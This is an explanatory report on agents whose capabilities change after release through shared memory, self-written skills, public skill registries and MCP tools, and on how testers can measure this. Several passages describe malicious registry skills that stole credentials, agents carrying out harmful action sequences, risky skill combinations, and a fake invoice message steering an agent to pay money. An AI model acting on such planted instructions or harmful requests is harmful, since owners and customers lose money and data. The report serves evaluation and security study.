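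In a task about company contracts, several agents filled in one table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on the resulting wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts on the marking list. Anthropic had Claude reflect on the failures, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki with a separate page for each contract, one agent per page, and the terms quoted word for word. Lorica reports that the new brief contained all 57 facts.

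It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from ending the overwriting, because the agents also began to quote the terms exactly. The revised instructions were based on failures in the same task that produced the final score, so testing them on new contracts would be fairer. Still, the first result is a warning that adding agents to a shared memory can lose information, even when each agent does its own part correctly.

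### IBM's version

IBM's ALTK-Evolve, like Anthropic's dreaming, tries to condense many transcripts into a small amount of advice. It looks through the record of an agent's completed tasks for general rules and keeps those that score well on frequency, impact and confidence. During a new task, it loads the relevant rules when the agent needs them.

IBM tested ALTK-Evolve on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks by calling the programming interfaces of simulated apps. IBM measured scenario goal completion, which gives credit only if an agent succeeds at every variant of a task. ALTK-Evolve raised this score by 8.9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on the hardest tasks.

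The figure is IBM's own, but it names a public benchmark that others can run. The announcement gives neither the model nor the starting score, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. A rise from 10 to 18.9 per cent would nearly double the number of completed scenarios, while a rise from 80 to 88.9 per cent would remove almost half of the failures. IBM says the improvement reflects generalisation, not memorisation. The measure partly supports this, since a memorised answer to one variant shouldn't solve the others. A gain on scenarios that weren't used to learn the rules would be stronger evidence.

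### Changes from sessions the agent took no part in

The bookkeeping agent has already picked up one new habit from a note the purchasing agent left for it. With a shared store, a single note can reach many agents at once. Diário de Notícias' *O teu agente sonha?*, an opinion column about dreaming, describes a hypothetical agent that mistakenly records a one-off exception for one customer as a general rule in shared memory. The next day, other agents apply the rule to every customer.

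The wholesaler could have the same problem. Suppose the owner tells the purchasing agent to accept one late delivery without a penalty, and a dream turns this into a note that late deliveries carry no penalty. The bookkeeping agent reads the note and stops deducting penalties from invoices. It may have done no work between its last correct invoice and its first wrong one. To find out how the note came about, a tester would need the purchasing agent's transcript and the record of the dream.

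A new agent can start with everything in the shared store, including mistakes. In the earlier notation, two agents that share a memory have the same $M_t$, so an update by either one changes both. A company with fifty such agents may have to test all of them after one edit, or at least one from each group that uses the memory differently.

How many sessions a note affects also depends on where it is stored. The agent has to look up most notes, but some harnesses load a short file at the start of every session. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main memory file. If a dream moves a mistaken note from a rarely used page into that opening part, the mistake can affect every session, even though the store contains no new information.

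### Testing a saved state

Saved versions make it possible to test the effect of an edit. The wholesaler's owner could give one fresh copy of the bookkeeping agent the store from before a suspicious dream, and another copy the store from after it. Both copies would code the same fifty invoices with the same model, tools and instructions. If the copy with the newer store did consistently worse over several runs, the owner could restore the changed notes one at a time until the error disappeared.

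Read-only access helps here because it keeps the agent from saving notes during the test, but it also means the test can't show how quickly the agent would learn from new work. To measure that, a tester would have to allow writing and start each run from a clean copy.

The platform keeps versions of individual files, but a test requires the whole store. To rebuild the store as it was on day 60, the tester has to find the version of each file that was current that day, including files since renamed or deleted. Exporting a full copy on day 60 is easier, and the same copy can serve as the snapshot for later scheduled tests.

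Archiving or deleting a store limits what a tester can recover. According to i-SCOOP, archiving a store permanently prevents developers from attaching it to new sessions, and deleting a store also removes its old versions. A company that deletes a store after an incident, perhaps for good privacy reasons, would also lose the means of reproducing the behaviour.

Restoring an old version may not remove a bad lesson permanently. Any copies of the lesson elsewhere would remain, as with Voyager's skills. If the transcript of the original session is still in the next batch, dreaming could also produce the same bad lesson again. The wholesaler would probably have to remove that session from the batch or add a note explaining that the late delivery was an exception, then run the fifty invoices again after the next dream.

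## Tools and skills that agents write or install: Memento-Skills and public registries

Anthropic's memory stores hold text, which an agent applies using the software it already has. Agents can also gain new procedures and software. Some write their own, as Voyager did in Minecraft. Others install them from a public registry, where one command can add a skill the agent has never used.

### How Memento-Skills rewrites a skill

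*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of a growing skill library to research and exam questions. Its agent runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, whose weights stay frozen, and starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web and running commands in a terminal. Each skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file, which explains what the skill is for and how to use it, and any prompts and scripts it needs.

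When a question arrives, a router picks the skill most likely to help. If no skill in the library fits, the agent can write a new one. The model follows the skill's steps and gives an answer, and a judge (a separate model call) compares that answer with the correct one.

If the answer is right, the system only updates the skill's success rate. If it is wrong, the system uses one model call to identify the skill most responsible for the error from the record of the attempt, and another to rewrite that skill's instructions or code. Once a skill's success rate falls below a threshold, the system stops patching it and either restructures its folder or writes a new skill. Before saving a change, the system can generate a test case, run the changed skill on it, and restore the old version if the judge rejects the result. The agent then tries the original question again.

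Like Voyager, Memento-Skills depends on clear feedback, which comes from a judge that has the correct answer. Jun Wang, who worked on the project, told VentureBeat that reliable self-improvement needs a well-designed way to assess performance. A single invented test is also a weak check. The bookkeeping agent's freight skill would have passed a test on another Danish invoice and still mishandled invoices from other suppliers.

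Gemini's weights never change, but the researchers did train the router, a small embedding model, to prefer skills that would do the job over skills that merely share vocabulary with the request. VentureBeat reports that task success was 80 per cent with the trained router, up from 50 per cent with keyword search. However, the same embedding model reached 79 per cent without the extra training, so the training made almost no difference to that result.

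### Gains on two benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on GAIA, which contains practical questions that require browsing and several steps of reasoning, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level academic questions. In each test, the agent built its skill library on one group of questions and then answered a separate group. The comparison agent also retrieved skills and received feedback, but it could not rewrite or add skills in response to failures.

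| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used for learning | 100 | 788 |
| Questions used for the test | 65 | 342 |
| Skills after learning (from 5) | 41 | 235 |
| Test score, comparison agent | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test score, full system | 66.0% | 38.7% |

The GAIA gain amounts to about nine of 65 questions, so some of it could be chance. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent never used most of its improved skills in the test, because no test question was similar enough. A few general skills may account for most of the gain.

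The result on Humanity's Last Exam is much stronger, with about 71 more correct answers. The exam's questions fall into eight subjects, and a skill the agent had refined on one biology question often helped with another. If a tester had scored the comparison agent on release day and a customer had then used the full system on several hundred similar questions, the tester's score would have been less than half the score the customer's agent could achieve.

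The paper also reports larger gains on the questions used for learning. On GAIA, the agent's success rate on these rose from 65.1 to 91.6 per cent over three rounds. But the agent was retrying questions it had already received feedback on, so the rise is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. Two benchmarks are also too few to settle whether self-written skills help on average.

### AgentFactory saves whole programs

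*AgentFactory* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that written advice is too unreliable for complex jobs and that an agent should keep the working program instead. In this system, a main agent splits a task into parts and writes a subagent for each one, which is a Python script that can call tools and a language model. If the task succeeds, the main agent decides which scripts to keep and saves each with a SKILL.md file. When a saved script fails on a later task, the main agent edits the code.

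One example is a subagent that writes README files, the short introductions that accompany software projects. The first version worked for only one project because its file paths were fixed in the code. The second used a language model to find the paths but had a fragile fallback. The third extracted them with a pattern-matching rule and was more reliable.

Saved subagents can also work outside AgentFactory. In a demonstration, Claude Code received two of them, one that transcribed audio and one that created online spreadsheets. It then received a recording of someone asking for a spreadsheet. Claude Code read the documentation, ran the first script to transcribe the request, and ran the second to create the spreadsheet. This is only one demonstration, but it resembles AutoGPT's use of Voyager's library in Minecraft.

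In the main experiment, AgentFactory saved subagents from 15 tasks, then attempted 15 similar ones with Claude Opus 4.6. Its main agent wrote an average of 2,971 tokens per task, compared with 6,210 for an agent that saved its lessons as text and 7,022 for one that saved nothing. These counts exclude tokens used inside the subagents, so the total reduction may be smaller. All the agents completed every task without a runtime error, so the experiment can't show whether AgentFactory became able to do anything new.

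*OpenKAGE* (2026) describes a system where agents reuse each other's code. The paper acknowledges that the system records whether a skill ran to the end but doesn't check whether it achieved the calling agent's goal. The system therefore doesn't detect a skill that runs without an error but does the wrong thing.

### Skills and tools from outside

The SKILL.md folder is also the basis of Agent Skills, a public standard that Anthropic developed and other companies have adopted. An agent that supports the standard sees only a short description of each skill at first, then loads the full instructions when a task calls for them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* calls this progressive disclosure, and it lets an agent keep many skills available without filling its prompt. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* lets users install skills with a single command for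 Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and many other agents.

Agents usually get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 to connect AI applications to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools (Kraishan, 2026, *Same Name, Different Server*). The harness adds descriptions of these tools to the model's prompt. The server may run on the user's computer or on a machine that somebody else controls.

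Public registries list skills and servers. One of them, ClawHub, is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. The table combines three earlier counts of skills cited in *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), three counts of ClawHub from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), and Kraishan's count of the official MCP registry.

| Date | Where | Entries |
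|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | One skill marketplace | 15,082 skills |
| January 2026 | The same marketplace | 73,193 skills |
| March 2026 | Three platforms and GitHub | 238,180 unique skills |
| 20 March 2026 | ClawHub | 33,399 skills |
| 22 June 2026 | ClawHub | 65,175 skills |
| 14 July 2026 | ClawHub | 68,096 skills |
| August 2026 | Official MCP registry | 21,643 servers |

Public registries contain fewer useful tools and skills than their entry counts suggest. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 MCP projects and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned. Growth has also slowed on ClawHub, where most of the skills listed in June dated from March and April. Still, an owner can change what an agent can do by installing a single skill.

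Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills and found signs of shell access (the ability to run commands on the computer) in 58 per cent and of network access in 57 per cent. Pandey and colleagues had a language model read 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. They found evidence of shell access in half, network access in 31 per cent, and access to passwords or other credentials in 13 per cent. The network figures may differ partly because Xiong and Zhang's search counted a web address in the text as a sign of network access. Both studies looked for signs of access in the skill files and did not measure what agents did with them. Pandey and colleagues haven't published their full scoring rubric.

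Some skills are malicious. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack campaign on ClawHub. By 5 February 2026, researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The skills installed software that stole passwords and keys. To publish one, an attacker needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

### How a new tool differs from a new note

A note changes how an agent uses the access it already has, so the accountant could detect the note's effect by rerunning the same fifty invoices. A new tool can also add actions that none of the test invoices require, as the wholesaler's bank connection did.

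One installation can add many tools. ClawHub's *RADAAR* listing, for example, describes a social media management plugin with 94. With these and a RADAAR account, an agent could schedule public posts and message customers. If the wholesaler installed the plugin, the accountant's test would still give a correct score for invoices but would cover none of the new actions.

An installed skill falls in between. Pandey and colleagues point out that a skill gives the agent no new access but directs it to use its existing access in new ways. For example, the bookkeeping agent might always have been able to run commands on the office computer but had no reason to until it got a skill for tidying up old files.

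*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) gives an example of how a skill can go wrong. The skill's script lists files that nobody has changed for a year, which is harmless, but its written instructions tell the agent to remove any file that looks unused. The agent has to decide what "unused" means, and may decide differently each time. The instruction stays in force until somebody uninstalls the skill, even if the user has forgotten about it.

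### Counting the pairs

New tools can also combine with old ones. An agent with $n$ tools has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs of tools. With 20 tools that makes 190, and with 21 it makes 210. Even if a tester had tried every pair before release, installing one more tool would create 20 untested pairs. For the bookkeeping agent, with its three tools, the 94 from RADAAR would create 4,653.

Most of these pairs will be irrelevant. It is hard to think of a task where combining a link shortener with a PDF reader creates the risk. The count is therefore an upper limit on the number of pairs to test, not an estimate of how many are dangerous. It also covers only pairs, and the twenty-first tool adds 190 new groups of three.

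Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how many pairs of real skills are risky. They tested all 211,575 pairs of 651 ClawHub skills that had each passed a check for dangerous capabilities. An automatic scanner flagged 22 per cent of the pairs, typically for combinations such as one skill that could read files and another that could send data over the network. People then reviewed a sample of 200 flagged cases and judged only about 18 per cent to be real risks, after weighting for how common each type was. The researchers roughly project that 4 per cent of all the pairs are risky. At that rate, one of the 20 new pairs in the example might deserve attention, though there is no particular reason to expect the same rate for another agent's tools.

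It's less clear how much the pairs themselves contribute to harm. In one of the team's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 began a harmful sequence of actions in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, compliance was highest when the agent had no skills installed. The model's tendency to comply with harmful requests therefore mattered more than which skills it had.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found a much larger effect. Harmful outcomes were almost absent when only one of two skills was installed, but with both they occurred in about a third of trials on average, and in more than 90 per cent with one of the models. The difference between the two studies probably comes from their set-ups. Wang, Qian and colleagues asked the agent directly for something harmful, which it could attempt with its ordinary tools. In *Benign in Isolation*, one skill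 found a target and the other acted on it, so the agent needed both.

If that explanation is right, a tester with limited time should begin with pairs of tools where one's output can become the other's input. For the wholesaler, an obvious pair is a tool that reads customers' messages and one that makes payments. A message that looked like an overdue invoice could lead the agent to send money.

### What inspection and permissions would reveal

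Skills installed from public registries are arguably fairly easy to control, because anyone can read the files before installing them and an owner can limit the agent's permissions. Both measures help, but they reveal different changes.

Reading a skill can expose a dangerous instruction, such as the one about unused files. A cryptographic fingerprint of each folder would also reveal any later edit, including the agent's own. Many of these edits won't matter. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found fairly small effects from revised skills in the agents it tested, so a full test after every edit would often be wasted.

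Few people seem to inspect the skills. About 78 per cent of ClawHub's June listings had no stars or comments, and even a star doesn't prove that anyone read the files. ClawHub also shows results from three automatic scanners, but Xiong and Zhang found that these disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. On a small set of skills that people had also judged, the best scanner caught 61 per cent of those needing attention and the worst caught 22 per cent. Inspection can also become harder later because files may disappear from public view. ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible during Xiong and Zhang's study, so an owner who may need an old version should keep a copy.

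Fingerprints are much less useful for a tool that runs on someone else's server, because its behaviour can change without any change to the owner's files. The official MCP registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show when a tool starts doing something different. Kraishan found that 51 per cent of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their registered description, packages or address, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine.

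Repeating the same calls can reveal changes that the registry doesn't record. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools gave different responses even though no server's recorded version had changed. Some differences are desirable, since a tool that reports prices should update its answers, but the owner would at least know to check.

Limits on permissions work better when they don't rely on the skill's author. The Agent Skills standard has a field for listing tools that the agent can use without asking, but other tools can remain available. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills filled in this field, and 59 per cent of those understated what their files could do. The wholesaler's owner would be safer with a read-only connection to the bank. The agent then couldn't make payments, whatever instructions its skills contained,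 and a record of permissions would show the day the owner lifted the restriction.

That record would show much less about an agent that writes its own skills. Memento-Skills began with web search and a terminal, which are enough to run a wide range of new programs. Its library grew from 5 skills to 235 on Humanity's Last Exam, quite possibly without any new permissions. The owner could have found the 230 new skills by inspecting the folders, but would have had to rerun the test to learn that the score had doubled.

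## Skill libraries that stop helping: SkillsBench, Library Drift and Ratchet

Memento-Skills doubled its score on Humanity's Last Exam with skills it had written for itself, but it learned from a judge that had the correct answers. A broader comparison, *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that human-written skills raised agents' pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. If that pattern held generally, most agents that save their own skills would gain nothing from them, and capability tests run at release would stay accurate for longer.

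### Skills from people and skills from models

SkillsBench contains tasks from professional work, such as analysing investment funds' regulatory filings or scheduling a factory's machines. An agent works on each task in an isolated environment, and a test script checks whether it passed. Li and colleagues tested seven agents, each a model paired with a harness, on 84 tasks in 11 fields, in a total of 7,308 runs. All seven attempted the tasks without skills and with human-written ones, and five also attempted them after writing their own. The table shows the pass rates of those five.

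| Model | No skills | Human-written skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | 11.0% |

The human-written skills often supplied a specific method that the models didn't use on their own. In a flood-risk task, for example, the skill named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to fit it in code. In a later version of the study, that skill raised the pass rate from 1.9 to 68.5 per cent. The skills the models wrote tended to be vague, such as advice to use a particular data library without explaining how.

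An ordinary user would probably gain less than 16.2 points. The organisers rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. They also supplied the skills each task needed, whereas agents in ordinary use have to choose from whatever is installed, as *SkillBuffBench* points out. Even under these favourable conditions, human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks.

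The later version covers 87 tasks and 18 pairings of model and harness. Human-written skills added 16.6 points on average, almost the same as before. Self-written skills did much worse, lowering the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three pairings tested with them. This doesn't mean models have become worse at writing skills, because both the procedure and the tasks had changed. One session now wrote the skills and a fresh one used them. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of the 87 tasks were in an earlier set of 86, and some of those had new instructions or skills.

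When Li and colleagues examined individual runs, they found that some of the loss had little to do with what the skills said. With Codex and Gemini CLI, ten of twelve attempts never opened the new skill at all. On another task, the agent used up its run writing the skill and never produced an answer. There were also real mistakes. One skill insisted that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and agents that followed it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The organisers later changed the marking to accept that reading as well.)

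SkillsBench's biggest limitation is that these agents wrote their skills before attempting the task. By contrast, Voyager saved a program only after it had worked in the game, and Memento-Skills rewrote its skills after failures. SkillsBench is good evidence that models struggle to write useful procedures in advance, but it provides little information about skills they learn from experience.

### How a library could get worse as it grows

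Even skills that an agent has learned from experience could stop helping once it has a lot of them. *Library Drift*, a workshop paper by Zhang, Cui and colleagues from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes that this happens because the agent keeps adding skills and never removes any based on their results. Searches of the library become less accurate, so the harness loads skills that don't suit the task, and performance stalls.

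Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent saves a skill after every correction and has 300 of them after a year. A dozen mention freight, and most of those apply to a single supplier. When an invoice arrives from a new Danish supplier, the search returns a freight skill written for another supplier, and the agent splits a charge it should have left alone. The owner corrects the mistake and the agent saves another freight skill, which makes the right one a little harder to find next time.

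This is plausible, but SkillsBench isn't good evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues cite its result for agent-written skills, which they give as a gain of zero, as a symptom of library drift. But the agents in SkillsBench wrote new skills for each task and had no growing library to search, so their skills must have failed for other reasons. A more relevant SkillsBench result is that tasks with one to three human-written skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained only 10. These were different tasks, though, so the number of skills may not be the cause.

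### Ratchet's rules

The same team built a system called Ratchet to prevent library drift (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, *Ratchet*, 2026). The agent works in rounds, each with one group of tasks for practice and a separate group for testing. It writes new skills only from its failures in practice. A single model with fixed weights solves the tasks, diagnoses the failures and writes the skills.

Ratchet writes a new skill only after at least three failures of the same kind within six rounds. After each failed practice task, a model call called the critic gives the error a short label. Ratchet merges labels with nearly the same meaning, so that two descriptions of one bug don't produce two skills. It writes nothing if an active skill already covers the problem, and it adds at most two skills per round.

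The model follows a fixed guide when it writes each skill. The skill must list mistakes the agent has made and include a concrete check to carry out before answering. It must not give vague advice or cover several patterns at once. Zhang and colleagues supplied this guide at the start of every run, so the library was not entirely the agent's own work.

Before each task, a router loads one skill or none. If the library has more than 20 active skills, two search methods first produce a shortlist, and the model then decides whether any of those skills suits the task. This decision matters because an ordinary search always returns a best match, even when nothing in the library applies.

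Ratchet removes skills according to their results. It gives each skill $s$ a score,

$$\hat{c}(s) = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}}$$

and retires the skill if the score is $-0.10$ or lower after at least 100 trials. The library can hold 50 active skills. When a new one would exceed that limit, the skill with the lowest score goes. Retired skills stay in storage and can return.

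The last rule restores an earlier library if the test score stays more than 0.10 below its best for five rounds in a row. This protects against a run of bad updates, but the test tasks can then influence which library is kept, so they are not completely independent of the learning.

### What each rule contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested Ratchet on 100 short programming tasks from the MBPP+ benchmark, using 60 for practice and 40 for the test. They chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 had failed at least once in five attempts. The model wrote each answer in one call and could not run its code. The team repeated the experiment with one part changed at a time, running each version three times for 100 rounds. The gain in the table is the average test score in the last ten rounds minus the average in the first ten.

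| Version | Highest score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 0.658 | +0.328 |
| No skills loaded | 0.375 | +0.002 |
| Router always loads the top search result | 0.492 | +0.077 |
| No writing guide | 0.592 | +0.187 |
| Harsh retirement (after 20 trials, at a score of 0 or lower) | 0.433 | −0.019 |
| No merging of similar labels | 0.708 | +0.374 |
| No check for an existing skill | 0.700 | +0.363 |
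| Limit of 100 active skills | 0.650 | +0.317 |
| New writing guide every ten rounds | 0.725 | +0.372 |

With the standard rules, the agent passed about 26 per cent of the test tasks at the start and 58 per cent in the last ten rounds. The model's weights never changed, so the gain shows that self-written skills can help when they come from real failures.

The evidence that unmanaged growth causes harm is much weaker. Both papers contrast Ratchet's gain of 0.328 with a gain of 0.002, and *Ratchet* attributes the lower figure in its conclusion to the absence of maintenance. But the agent loaded no skills in the lower-scoring run, so the comparison shows that having a library helped without showing whether maintaining it did.

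None of the runs let the library grow without retirement or a limit. The closest was the run with room for 100 skills instead of 50, which had about the same average gain but more varied results. The standard version wrote about 152 skills per run, so removing the limit and the retirement rule would have been a simple test of the theory.

The claim that irrelevant skills do harm has better support. When the router had to load the top search result, the gain fell to less than a quarter of the standard figure, so being allowed to load nothing helped a lot, at least in a library of this size. The two rules against duplicate skills were unnecessary. Scores were slightly higher without them, although that difference could be chance.

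### A rising score from two settings

The clearest evidence about maintenance alone comes from the version with harsh retirement. It used the same model, tasks and writing guide as the standard version and differed only in how many trials a skill got and how low its score had to be before removal. The library added nothing over 100 rounds with one pair of settings, while the agent's score more than doubled with the other.

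So changing only the maintenance rules can turn a library with flat performance into one that improves. The flat library's harsh rules probably removed useful skills before they could contribute much, and its problem was not too many skills. If a success means a passed task, a threshold of zero removes any skill that fails at least half its trials. The model passed only about a quarter of these tasks without help, so a skill could improve the model's results a lot and still be removed.

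A capability test could easily miss this. Suppose a company tests an agent with the harsh settings and then relaxes them. An immediate retest would give about the same score, because the model, tools and skills would be unchanged. The agent would improve over the following weeks, as the library began to keep skills it had been discarding. A record of the agent's configuration should therefore include the rules for retiring skills. It should also include the guide for writing them, because removing the guide alone cut the gain by 0.141.

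A tester might be able to estimate roughly how far a skill library could raise an agent's score by letting the newly installed agent try each task many times. Zhang and colleagues expect Ratchet to make better use of what the model already knows, without teaching it anything new. If they are right, most tasks that an agent solves reliably with a mature library should be ones it could already solve occasionally. The team hasn't tested this, and it might not apply to skills that record facts about the outside world, such as how a particular supplier bills for freight.

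### The result on SWE-bench Verified

Ratchet also worked with a more capable agent. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, using 90 for practice and 60 for testing. Claude Code could browse files, run tests and revise its work, and it received Ratchet's skills in a file it read at startup. Its average score rose from 0.65 before it had any skills to a peak of 0.87 within 20 rounds.

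The gain of 0.22 is probably too high because it is measured at the peak score, which is the best of many noisy results. On MBPP+, the agent that loaded no skills still peaked 0.09 above its starting score. The team reports only the peak for SWE-bench Verified because 20 rounds were too few for a stable average. Running the agent for 20 rounds without skills would show how much of the rise was luck.

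### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that a library under Ratchet's rules can't do unlimited damage. They call the result non-divergence. If $p_0$ is the agent's chance of passing a task without a skill, the expected pass rate with the library is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[p_0] - (\tau + \epsilon) - C\delta$$

Here $\tau$ is the retirement threshold (0.10) and $\epsilon$ is the margin of error in a skill's score after 100 trials (about 0.20). $C$ is the limit on active skills (50), and $\delta$ is the chance that any one skill's error exceeds that margin (0.001).

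In the proof, a skill that survives 100 trials has a measured contribution above $-0.10$, so its true contribution is unlikely to be below about $-0.30$. The last term adds 0.05 for the chance that at least one of the 50 scores is badly wrong, so the library should lower the pass rate by no more than 0.35. Without a threshold or a limit on the number of skills, the same argument doesn't limit how far the pass rate could fall.

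The floor is too low to be much use here. On the MBPP+ tasks, the agent's pass rate without skills was about 0.26, so subtracting 0.35 puts the floor below zero. For SWE-bench Verified, the floor would be 0.30, less than half of Claude Code's score with no library.

The proof also seems wrong to assume that a skill's score is an unbiased estimate of how much the skill changes the pass rate. The score is the success rate minus the failure rate, with no adjustment for how often the agent would have passed without the skill. A skill that raises the pass rate on hard tasks from 26 to 40 per cent therefore scores $0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$, and Ratchet removes it. A skill that lowers the pass rate on easy tasks from 90 to 60 per cent scores $+0.20$ and stays. The proof doesn't cover skills with fewer than 100 trials.

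A better proof could fix these problems, but the proposition would still only limit how much worse the agent can get, and a safety tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs a limit on how much the agent can improve.

### Losing earlier abilities

Ratchet used the same 60 tasks throughout, so its results can't show what happens when an agent's work changes. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, studied agents that moved from one kind of task to another. They compared ordinary self-improvement with a version that protected whatever had helped on earlier tasks, testing workflows, skills, model weights and memory separately. The table gives some of the agents' scores on the earlier tasks after they adapted to new ones.

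| What changed | Earlier tasks | Ordinary version | Protected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Simple customer-service tasks | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills | Algebra | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Model weights | Anatomy questions | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Memory | Three kinds of maths problem | 81.6% | 83.3% |

These differences measure how much protection helped rather than how much the agents forgot. For memory, Yu and colleagues also give the average score before the new tasks, 83.9 per cent. The ordinary version lost 2.3 percentage points from that score, and the protected version lost 0.6.

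The workflow result is the largest, though the 11-point difference amounts to about eight of 68 simple tasks. After each failure on a complex task, the model rewrote the workflow, often adding another check. Each check was reasonable on its own, but together they made the agent reject valid actions that were slightly unusual. The ordinary version also did worse than the protected one on complex tasks (23.9 per cent against 33.4), so at least in this case, the agent wasn't trading old abilities for new ones.

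Limiting a library's size risks discarding good skills, as the skill experiment showed. When the library was full, the ordinary version removed the agent's least-used skills, so as the work moved from geometry to number theory, it discarded geometry skills that were still good. Ratchet removes skills by score instead, but its limit could cause a similar problem. The bookkeeping agent might use one skill only once a year, to close the annual accounts. A few bad results in the first year could give that skill the lowest score in the library, and a new skill would then replace it before the agent could improve the score.

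An average can also hide rare but severe losses. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents on simulated trading before and after they learned three unrelated kinds of task. An agent that saved nothing did worse on the second test in 23.6 per cent of cases, purely because its results varied. An agent using the SkillOpt method did worse in 20.8 per cent of cases, but its average loss in those cases was 5.6 points on the benchmark's scale, compared with 3.1 for the agent that saved nothing. Counting only how often scores fell would therefore make SkillOpt look safe.

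### Checks made when an update is saved

An obvious precaution is to test each new skill before saving it, as Memento-Skills can. Lin and colleagues examined how well such tests predict later results. At each step, the agent proposed several versions of a skill document and tried them out, and a rule determined whether one of them replaced the current document. The researchers then tested all the versions on trading episodes the agent had never seen.

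The agent's own check agreed with the unseen results only 56.9 per cent of the time. A stricter rule, which required an improvement and no decline on earlier cases, did no better, at 55.8 per cent. How close these rates are to chance depends on how many of the proposed updates help, but they are too low for the check to be a good basis for deciding what an agent should keep permanently.

The stricter rule still helped. The agent saved far fewer updates, the rate of harmful ones fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, and average results on unseen episodes improved. But the agent also became more likely to pass over a version that would have been better, which it did 16.5 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards worked mainly by making the agent more cautious, not by helping it recognise good updates.

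Choosing among more versions can worsen results when the check used to compare them is inaccurate. When the agent proposed four versions instead of one, the best of them was better than before, but performance on less familiar episodes fell sharply. This is probably because some versions happen to suit the few cases in the check, and the agent is more likely to pick one of those when it has more versions to choose from.

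Trading results are very noisy, and each agent had only five chances to learn. Checks should be more reliable where feedback is clearer, as in programming.

If an agent approves its own updates, a log showing that every saved skill passed its test is therefore weak evidence that the agent has improved, or even that it hasn't got worse. Small error rates also add up. If each decision had a 6.2 per cent chance of saving something harmful, and the decisions were independent, an agent that made 20 of them would have a 72 per cent chance of saving at least one harmful update. The wholesaler's accountant could guard against this by holding back some invoices that the agent never sees and testing it on them after every few updates. The agent must not learn from the results, or they will become part of its own check.

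Lin and colleagues found that agents often wrote better skills than the ones they saved. A more accurate check for deciding which skills to save could therefore make an agent more capable even if it wrote nothing new. If the rejected skills are still in storage, as Ratchet's retired skills are, a developer could run the better check on them and produce a stronger agent in an afternoon.

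## Measuring improvement from experience: Continual Learning Bench

An agent can score high on a series of tasks without learning from them, since the model may already have been good at the work or the tasks may have been easy. To measure learning, a tester can compare the agent's score with that of its stateless baseline, which is the same agent reset before every task. Apart from luck, the difference between the two scores comes from experience.

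*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) applies this comparison to twelve pairings of a model with a way of keeping experience. Ratchet and Memento-Skills each used comparison runs of their own design, so it is hard to say which system learned more, but *Continual Learning Bench* gives every system the same tasks.

### Six sequences with something to discover

The benchmark has 301 problems, divided into six sequences. The problems in each sequence share hidden facts or patterns that an agent can work out from experience but that its model is unlikely to have learned in training.

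| Sequence | Problems | What the agent can discover | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels transmitters use, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied channels correctly |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where the important code is and how to test it | Fixing the bug in few steps |
| Patient survival | 20 study reports | Which traits predict survival across differently labelled studies | Better estimates than a simple average |
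| Database questions | 40 questions | What the tables, columns and units mean | Correct answers after few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed betting habits | Profit |
| Sales forecasting | 12 annual forecasts | Growth rates and price effects that stay constant | Accurate forecasts |

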